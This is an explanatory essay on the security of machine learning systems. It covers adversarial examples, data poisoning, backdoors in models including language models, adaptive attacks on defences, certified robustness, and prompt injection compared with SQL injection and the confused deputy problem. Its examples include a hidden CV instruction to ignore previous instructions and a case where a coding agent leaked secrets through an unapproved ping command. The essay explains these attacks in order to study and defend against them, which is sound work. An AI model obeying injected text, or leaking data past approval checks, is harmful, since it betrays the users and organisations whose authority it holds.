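Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. A typical limit for images, given in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is that no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The limit is a rough way to ensure that the picture still shows the same thing. Without it, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would count as an attack, because the model's answer changes.

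Such small changes can matter because their effects can add up across many pixels. For example, if a model multiplies 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, by weights of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, moving every value up or down at random by about 0.031 (8/255) typically shifts the total by only 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight shifts the total by 3.1, a hundred times as much. In a deep network, the attacker can find the right directions with the slope calculation used in training. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), attackers can often reduce a model to random guessing in this way, even at tasks where it normally outperforms people. Some of these images also seem to fool people who have little time to look.

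The virus writers in Anderson's history had a similar aim. They wrote polymorphic viruses, which encrypted most of their code with a new key in each copy. Attackers also evaded network intrusion detectors by splitting their data into pieces that the detector and the target computer reassembled differently, so that the target received the attack while the detector registered harmless traffic. In both cases, as with a misread image, the attacker exploited a gap between what the checker recognised and what it was supposed to recognise.

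Defenders could close much of that gap. An encrypted virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, so antivirus companies ran suspicious programs in a simulated computer and then searched its memory. A detector can likewise reassemble traffic by the same rules the target uses. These remedies work because there is an exact answer to what a program does or what a computer receives. No such procedure exists for determining what a picture shows, because that depends on the human judgement the model was supposed to replace.

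Attackers of conventional systems also have less freedom, since an altered virus must still run. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes attacks in cyber security as fundamentally different from those in other fields, and notes that most research has been on images.

Digital watermarking may be a closer precedent than viruses. A watermark is information hidden in a signal such as an image, for instance to show who owns it. An attacker tries to remove it by changing the image so that it crosses the detector's boundary between "marked" and "unmarked", much as an evasion attack moves an image across a classifier's boundary. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes how the watermarking and machine learning fields worked on these problems separately, and applies defences from each to the other.

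*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* argues that the difficulties are "in many ways not unique to ML", because conventional systems also have unpredictable bugs and code that is hard to interpret. It describes how a defender may be unable to tell an attack from a merely new input. Intrusion detection has this problem too, but an analyst there can often settle a doubtful case by checking what the traffic did to the target.

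### Poisoning

Theorists studied a severe form of poisoning decades ago. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) let an adversary replace each training example with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and the internal state of the learning program. Kearns and Li were thinking mainly of accidents, such as a faulty teacher, unreliable transmission or hardware errors, but they assumed the worst case because such accidents can corrupt data unpredictably.

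They proved that if a learner must keep its error rate below ε whatever the data look like, then β has to be smaller than

ε/(1 + ε).

A learner can keep its error rate below 10% only if the adversary controls less than about 9.1% of the examples, or one in 11. A hypothetical spam filter shows why. A company trains the filter on one collection of spam and another of legitimate mail. Lottery messages are always spam and staff messages are always legitimate. Only one of two other kinds, pharmacy offers and loan offers, is spam, and the filter has to learn which.

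Suppose that genuine spam is nine-tenths lottery messages and one-tenth pharmacy offers, while legitimate mail is nine-tenths staff messages and one-tenth loan offers. The attacker replaces one in 11 spam examples with a loan offer, and one in 11 legitimate examples with a pharmacy offer. Every 11 examples labelled spam then contain, on average, nine lottery messages, one pharmacy offer and one loan offer. Every 11 labelled legitimate contain nine staff messages and one offer of each kind. If loan offers were the real spam and pharmacy offers were legitimate, the attacker could produce the same data by swapping the two kinds of offer. Because the data is the same in both situations, any filter will misjudge a tenth of the spam or of the legitimate mail in at least one of them. More data or a faster computer would not help. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026)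 still gives this as the limit for an adversary who can tamper with whole examples.

Below that limit, learning can still succeed. Kearns and Li showed that if β is less than a quarter of ε, a rule that comes close to fitting as many examples as possible will be accurate enough, given sufficient data, although finding such a rule may take too long. Random mistakes in the labels are also far less harmful than malicious ones, and some kinds of rule can be learned even when random mistakes affect nearly half the labels. An engineer who tested a training program only with random mistakes would therefore badly overestimate its resistance to an attacker, as with random and deliberate bit flips.

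*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017) points out that impossibility proofs like this one can be read as poisoning attacks. It adds that the adversary in the older proofs knows even the learner's random choices, which a real attacker might not.

In a more important respect, the 1993 theory understates the danger to language models, because it measures poison as a share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They needed almost the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in each model. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poison needed was about 43 times smaller.

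This does not contradict the theorem, because the two studies measure different kinds of harm. Kearns and Li judge a rule by its average error on data like its training data, and they accept that it may in effect ignore cases that are very rare in such data. A backdoor depends on such a case. If ordinary users never type the trigger phrase, the backdoor adds nothing to the average error, so a poisoned model can meet the 1993 standard.

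*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) studies an adversary who wants the model to get one particular input wrong. It finds that a learner that can resist this adversary also works in Kearns and Li's setting.

### Backdoors and Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs.

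Ken Thompson first changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, that program would accept an extra password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The altered binary would reinsert them each time it compiled the compiler, leaving "no trace in source anywhere".

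Earlier in the lecture, Thompson taught a compiler the code for a new character in the same way. The source had to contain the code number only once, and after that each compiler binary carried it into the next. He called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". This goes much further in a trained network, where reading the training program reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned.

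Programmers eventually found a countermeasure, which David A. Wheeler set out in a PhD dissertation. They compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output with the suspect binary. If nobody has tampered with the binary, the two should match bit for bit. A bank that had bought a model could attempt something similar by repeating the training with the same data and the same random numbers. This would cost as much as the original training and would still not detect a backdoor hidden in the random numbers.

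*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well in every test the bank runs, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it tell applicants, for a fee, how to change a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

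Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions, which make different assumptions:

| | Backdoor based on digital signatures | Backdoor in the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer whose first weights stay random |
| What the inspector can use | The model's answers | The weights, the training data and the random numbers |
| Unproven assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are infeasible to solve |
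| Weakness | Someone who reads the network may notice the signature check | Anyone who compares an input with its altered version learns the key |

A related construction for another type of one-layer network assumes instead that finding a planted pattern in a random graph is infeasible. All the proofs also assume that the inspector has limited computing time. In the signature construction, only the holder of the key can produce inputs that trigger the backdoor. An inspector without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

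Dual EC DRBG, a cryptographic random number generator that NIST once standardised, is a closer precedent for the proof about random numbers than Thompson's compiler is. Researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a key for predicting its output, and NIST later withdrew it.

Thompson warned that such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels of the machine, but he proved nothing about detection. Goldwasser and colleagues did, though only for a narrow class of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that their proof for inspectors who can see the weights assumes those weights come from a known random distribution, which is not true of an ordinary pre-trained model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice construction, an attacker without the key can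 efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor is hard to detect but gives its owner no real advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction covers deep networks, and even an observer with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish the altered models from unaltered ones. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The key also works differently, letting its owner make a large change to an input while barely changing the network's output. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network treated a heavily altered picture of an ankle boot as closer to the original than a picture of another ankle boot was.

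Like Thompson, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a buyer cannot rely on inspection alone. One remedy is for the bank to control how the model is made. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company used them and followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This remedy also helps only if the bank knows which procedure to ask for, and many buyers hire a company because they lack that knowledge.

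### Defences that fell to adaptive attackers

Other defences also failed, as distillation had in the two cases described earlier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven worked mainly by making the slopes useless to an attacker, for example by rounding the input, but images that the network would misread still existed. They defeated six of these defences completely and one partially. The other two defences had trained the network on attacked images.

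By 2020, researchers in the field knew that a defence has to withstand an adaptive attacker, who studies it and changes methods accordingly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 of the published defences they examined, even though most of the inventors had tried to test their defences against such attackers.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safeguards, and against instructions hidden in text the model reads. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but against most of the defences, the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

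Nasr and colleagues ran a loop that proposes attacks, scores the results and improves the most promising ones, using whichever version of the loop seemed most likely to beat each defence. A defence called Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded against this defence and a similar one as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search using the loop succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found 178 successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching. In every scenario where the researchers compared people with fixed attacks, people succeeded and the fixed attacks failed.

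These figures do not measure what an attack would cost a criminal, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large computing budget. The 12 defences are not a random sample, and the attack success rates are not comparable across defences. But the inventors had claimed that their defences were robust, and a single working attack refutes such a claim.

### The comparison with cryptography

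Cryptographers have assumed since the 19th century that the enemy knows how a cipher works. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that only the key should have to stay secret, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design is the same idea. Machine learning researchers apply it when they test a defense against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defense works and designs the attack to defeat it.

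Some researchers have also tried to borrow the secret key from cryptography. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) used a secret key to transform each input before classifying it. The attacker could know everything about the system except the key. The defence worked against the best-known attacks of the time, but the evidence is experimental, and later attacks have often overturned evidence of this kind.

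Modern cryptography offers a different kind of evidence, called a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a particular mathematical problem, such as one about lattices. The problem may be easier than people think, since nobody has proved that it is hard. But mathematicians can study the same problem for decades, whereas each new defence for a model has no such history. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs are also reductions, but they protect the attacker's secret.

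Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, but they distinguish the amount needed to break cryptography from a few days on graphics processors. A common cryptographic key length is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. Trying them all at a billion billion keys a second would take roughly 11 trillion years. But if a cluster of processors can break a defence in 24 hours, an attacker can rent that cluster.

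Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because cryptographic functions rely on rigid arithmetic. A minor change can destroy their security, and less rigid designs are almost always insecure. Pope drew a similar contrast between ciphers and neural networks. Bogdanov and colleagues found an exception. The random compressing layer in their construction is a natural part of some networks and is as hard to attack as certain cryptographic schemes. So far this layer has helped to hide backdoors, but they suggest that a model's maker could also use the hidden key to prove who trained the model.

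Cryptography is an unusually demanding standard for comparison. No proof by reduction protects a typical web browser or operating system, and their makers also find and patch flaws in a continuing contest with attackers. Papernot asked whether machine learning had to repeat this arms race, and noted that letting several models vote can improve security, whereas running several operating systems on one network usually makes it harder to secure. But an attack that transfers between models can still defeat the vote.

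### What certified robustness proves

Researchers can defend against small changes to an input with a proof instead of countering each new attack. The proof, called a robustness certificate, guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer to a given input, whatever method the attacker uses.

One way to obtain such a proof is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant K, the most that its output can change for each unit of change in the input. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give the safe radius for a model that chooses between two answers according to the sign of its score f(x):

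|f(x)|/K.

If K is 1 and a photograph scores 0.6, no change smaller than 0.6 can bring the score to zero. Calculating K exactly is hard, but multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit. With ten layers that can each double a difference, the limit is 1,024, and the certified radius shrinks to about 0.0006, even if the network never actually amplifies a difference that much. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances, so that each contributes a factor of 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the certificate then takes no more computation than running the network once.

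The main alternative, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. Its guarantee holds only with a stated high probability. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these as the two leading approaches when the size of a change is measured by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

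Researchers usually score a model by the share of test images that it both classifies correctly and certifies. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 with randomized smoothing, and a team led by Nicholas Carlini reached 71% in 2022. Lipschitz networks long did poorly on ImageNet, and most had no more than 32 million weights. Hu and colleagues built Lipschitz networks with one to two billion weights and report an improvement of up to 8% over earlier ones at a radius of 1.

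A radius of 1 is small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of length 1 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by less than one of its 255 brightness steps. If every value moves by eight steps, the limit in the usual attack experiments, the length of the change is about 12. Certificates of this size also do not cover a patterned T-shirt or a cropped logo. The test score counts only correct answers, but a certificate for a new photograph guarantees only that changes within the radius will not alter the model's answer, which may be wrong.

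Certificates can also miss backdoors. A certificate rules out only small changes that have a large effect, while Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor relies on large changes that don't affect the network's output. The backdoor therefore works even in networks with a limited Lipschitz constant.

Goldwasser and colleagues' result also limits certification. An efficient method that could certify all honestly trained networks of a certain kind would reveal which networks had backdoors, because it could not certify the backdoored versions, in which a slight change to any input can flip the answer. No such method can exist where such backdoors are undetectable. A Lipschitz certificate avoids this problem for changes within its radius, because the proof is valid whoever trained the network, but the network's designers have to plan for it from the start.

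### Why language models made the problems harder

Rando and colleagues argue that even the simple problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that research on language models has moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

In an image experiment, the attacker succeeds if the model's label is wrong, but a jailbreak succeeds if the model's text is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Limits on the attacker's input also make less sense for jailbreaks, because instructions for building a bomb are unacceptable whatever the user typed. Researchers therefore allow any input, but then they have to decide what counts as an attack. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness.

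Researchers sometimes also let attackers retrain the model, since anyone can do this when the weights are public. Studying this attack on an image classifier would be pointless, because the attacker could simply train it to give wrong answers.

Attacks on language models are also harder to search for, because text consists of separate tokens and an attacker cannot change a word slightly in the direction of the gradient. Skilled people still find better attacks than programs do. In this respect, language models resemble conventional computer systems more than image classifiers do. Nasr and colleagues point out that people have always devised most of the best attacks on computers, and that attacks on image classifiers were the exception.

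Evaluation has also become less reliable. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly while missing all the harmful answers that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect safety score, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well. Experiments are difficult to repeat because companies may change their models without announcing it.

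The most rigorous test for backdoors compares a poisoned model with a clean one trained the same way, but a single training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Language models also go through several stages of training, and a later stage may erase a backdoor that an attacker planted earlier.

The paper's full title claims that the field is "not making any progress", which is stronger than the paper's argument. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack and that layers of safeguards have protected users. They think the worst case has barely improved, and Nasr and colleagues' results support them. They also discuss a more favourable reading, that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They reply that a field unable to solve its carefully defined problems is unlikely to solve vaguer ones, and recommend that researchers who want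 to advance the science return to problems they can state exactly.

Instructions hidden in text are easier to define than jailbreaks in one respect, because the attacker often wants a specific action that a researcher can check for, such as the agent sending an email the user never requested.

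## Prompt injection compared with SQL injection

An agent that sends such an email has carried out an instruction in text that it was only supposed to process. Attackers have exploited the same mistake in databases since the late 1990s, and programmers have a remedy that also stops attacks nobody has thought of yet. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after the database attack, SQL injection. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that he considered the underlying mistake to be the same. If he is right, the remedy might also work against prompt injection.

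### A query built by joining strings

SQL is the language in which most programs give commands to databases. Suppose a recruitment agency's website lets applicants type their surname to check whether their application has arrived. The program builds its command by joining three pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM applications WHERE surname = '" + input + "'"`

If an applicant types Chen, the database receives

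`SELECT * FROM applications WHERE surname = 'Chen'`

and returns the applications under that name. If an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, the command becomes

`SELECT * FROM applications WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the x closes the text that the program had opened, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Because 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the attacker gets the whole table.

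An applicant named O'Brien can activate the same fault by accident. Her apostrophe also closes the text early, and the database reports a syntax error. The programmer could delete apostrophes from the input, but the program would then search for OBrien and miss her application. Attackers could also still inject SQL through a field that expects a number, because there are no quotation marks to close.

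A parameterised query removes the fault. The program sends a command with a placeholder,

`SELECT * FROM applications WHERE surname = ?`

and passes the input separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the input, so nothing in the input can change that structure. When the attacker tries again, the database looks for someone whose surname is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. O'Brien finds her application. The programmer does not need to recognise attacks for this to work.

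The remedy for SQL injection did not end the attacks quickly. The security company Malwarebytes dates the first documented SQL injection to 1998 and notes that such attacks still occur. According to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), they peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches.

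### A CV with hidden text

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article because he had noticed that many security professionals assume prompt injection works like SQL injection, which he considers dangerous. In his example, a recruiting system adds each candidate's CV to a prompt that instructs a language model to score whether the CV meets the employer's requirements. One candidate's CV contains a sentence, hidden from recruiters perhaps by using white text on a white background, that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

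Like the website, the program has joined trusted and untrusted text. To use the database's remedy, the developer would have to pass the CV separately and fix what the model will do before it reads the CV, but a standard language model has no separate input for this. The instruction and the CV become one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates the next token from the whole sequence. The developer can put markers around the CV, but the markers are also tokens, and their effect depends on what the model has learned about them.

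Even with a second input, attackers could mislead a model without giving it an instruction. A database can compare surnames character by character without interpreting them, but a recruiting system is useful only if the content of the CV affects the score. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a model acts on data, its outputs must reflect that data. For example, a software tool's description may include misleading usage examples, and an agent that copies them will make the wrong calls.

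Sometimes the user also wants the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as the documentation for an unfamiliar tool it has to use. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. Browsers made this safer by checking where each script comes from and restricting what it can access. Agents usually have no reliable record of where an instruction came from, and no way to confine its effects within the model.

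### The confused deputy

David C prefers a comparison with an older problem. Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no right to write to the billing file named it as the debugging output file, and the compiler, which did have permission, overwrote the records.

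Hardy argues that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users could legitimately write there.

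His solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and customers would supply one for their output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct output to it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data must not influence trusted data.

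The recruiting system is like the compiler. It has the recruiter's authority to approve candidates, and a candidate gets it to use that authority for their own benefit. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable", and argues that developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He writes that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

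A model differs less from Hardy's compiler when it takes actions than when it makes judgements. Capabilities protected the compiler by changing the system so that a suspicious request had no effect, even though the compiler was no better at spotting one. Engineers can do the same for a model that sends emails or deletes files. They cannot do it for a model that scores CVs, because the attacker's aim is to change the model's judgement.

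### Whether the weakness is permanent

David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and that there is "a good chance" of this, though he does not claim to have proved it. His reason is that current models only predict the next token. However, a model that predicts tokens could in principle separate instructions from data by never following instructions placed between two markers. Nobody knows how to train a large model to do this for every input, or how to check that it does.

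*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which shares several authors with Christodorescu and colleagues' report, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data, but it does not prove this either. It also lists basic open questions, including how to define the separation precisely and whether anyone can build a practical model that provably respects it. The main evidence for the conjecture is that many defences have failed, such as those Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks. These failures are good evidence about existing methods but weaker evidence about architectures that nobody has built.

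Some researchers are trying to change the architecture. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "approve" starts with the same embedding whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of all tokens that come from data. If an embedding had only two numbers, a quarter turn would change (3, 4) into (−4, 3), which has the same length but points in another direction. An earlier design, ISE, adds a learned offset to the embedding instead.

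A candidate cannot forge this mark by typing something, because the program applies it based on where the text came from. This makes it similar to the separate input of a parameterised query. But the database also has a fixed rule that the input cannot alter the command, while the model has to learn from examples what the rotation means. These designs could make separation more reliable, but they don't guarantee it.

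Others train standard models to rank their sources, with the developer's instructions first, the user's second and text from tools last. Newer models resist common attacks much better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 test attacks on each of five models with no other protection. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling GPT-5.5 immune, because other researchers have had some success with adaptive attacks against every frontier model they tested.

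Detectors that look for instructions in data can be attacked in the same way as the models they protect. In one method, a second model reads the data and must then repeat a secret key. If it fails, something in the data has probably interfered. But the key is in the same text as the attack, so an attacker can tell the model to both return the key and carry out the malicious task. Filters can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. In a test reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), one filter reduced an agent's completion rate on these tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks tailored to the agent still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

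### Least privilege and information flow

Because of this, David C recommends safeguards outside the model. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For instance, while the recruiting system reads a CV, it should be able to do only what the candidate could do.

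This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, but it is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent may learn its task from a single sentence. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the job is done. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue, so the permissions have to change. The agent may already have read untrusted text, which could influence any new permissions that a model proposes. Clearing the agent's memory first would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

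A suitable policy helps a great deal where someone can write one. Christodorescu and colleagues cite Progent, a language for rules about which tools an agent may use and when. In one evaluation, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 41.2% to 2.2%, and the agents remained useful.

An agent's permissions, like its actions, can be dangerous in combination even if each is harmless alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve other people's access to it.

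Policies can also have gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that began with instructions hidden in a code file. The agent read secret keys from the developer's computer and then ran `ping`, a command that checks whether another machine responds. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. The agent included the secrets in the address it gave to `ping`, and the computer sent them to the attacker's server when it looked up the address.

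The agent may well need such a key for legitimate work, such as uploading finished software. Information-flow control therefore limits where data can go after a program has read it. The system attaches labels such as "secret" or "untrusted" to data, and anything calculated from the data inherits them. A rule can then allow the key to reach only the upload service.

A language model makes these labels much less useful. Its output may depend on everything it has read, so a safe system must assume that every output inherits every label. After an agent has read one secret file and one web page, everything it writes is labeled both secret and untrusted, and a strict system may block nearly everything it tries to do. In *SPA* (2026), adding information-flow control to an agent reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero, but also reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. The agent already made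 its plan before reading untrusted data, so few attacks succeeded even without the added control.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, avoids much of this problem by tracking labels outside the model. It builds on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM design, in which a privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text, has no tools, and stores its answers in named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents.

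Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in Willison's design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The plan does not change, but the document goes to the wrong person. A parameterised query has the same limit, since it protects the structure of the command but does not check whether the value is correct.

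CaMeL adds checks on the values. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model, which has seen only the request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. The quarantined model reads the email, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
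3. The interpreter records where each value came from. The address came from the email, which an outsider may have written, so the address is untrusted too.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching email is always allowed, but sending it requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

The program has the same role as the SQL command with its placeholder, because it is complete before any untrusted text arrives. The interpreter is ordinary software that engineers can inspect. CaMeL's labels record where a value came from and who may read it, and the policy uses them to allow or refuse an action. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they work differently from Hardy's.

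CaMeL does not prevent every kind of harm. The quarantined model can still produce a false summary, and the policy will not block it if the recipient is trusted. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Policies that are too strict make the system ask for approval so often that users tire and accept everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that prompt injection is not fully solved.

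CaMeL's effect on task completion depends on the test. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, while completing a comparable number of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, found a larger drop on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work to four specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The researchers had set no policies, so these losses do not include any tasks that a policy would have blocked.

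Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and then decide how to read it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that reads it before seeing any output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

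### The joined string returns

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that several agents can be insecure together even if CaMeL protects each one. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a hidden instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator has the records summarised, then adds the summary to the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" to form a request for a third agent.

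The third agent repeats the recruitment website's mistake. It treats the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the hidden instruction and writes a program with an extra line that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can pass results to one another in their instructions. The proof concerns the connections between agents and does not depend on how easily the models are fooled.

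The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, closely resembles a parameterised query. Each message between agents has one part for instructions and another for variables, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In an adapted version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average.

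The attacks in this test did not adapt to the defence, so the zero is weaker evidence than the interpreter's rule. Even with the rule, untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If a program pays an invoice when the quarantined model classifies it as genuine, a forged invoice may still get paid.

### Six design patterns

Developers can also restrict what an agent can do without adopting all of CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

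| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action through the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of an email in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Have the attacker's own document misjudged |
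| Dual LLM | The model that reads untrusted text has no tools | Falsify the text it produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Distort the search made from the prompt |

One of their case studies closely matches the NCSC's example. A system that gives all the CVs to one model at once is highly vulnerable, because one candidate's hidden text can also discredit the others. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each CV and fills in a fixed form with entries such as years of experience, and ordinary code then ranks the candidates. Hidden text can still improve a candidate's own entries, but it cannot affect anyone else's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could achieve much the same by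 sending a particularly good-looking CV.

The candidate in David C's example might therefore still get an interview. The pattern limits the damage to that one interview, and the interviewer may well notice that the candidate did not deserve it. Many employers would accept that risk, but it would be unacceptable in a system that approved loans without further checks.

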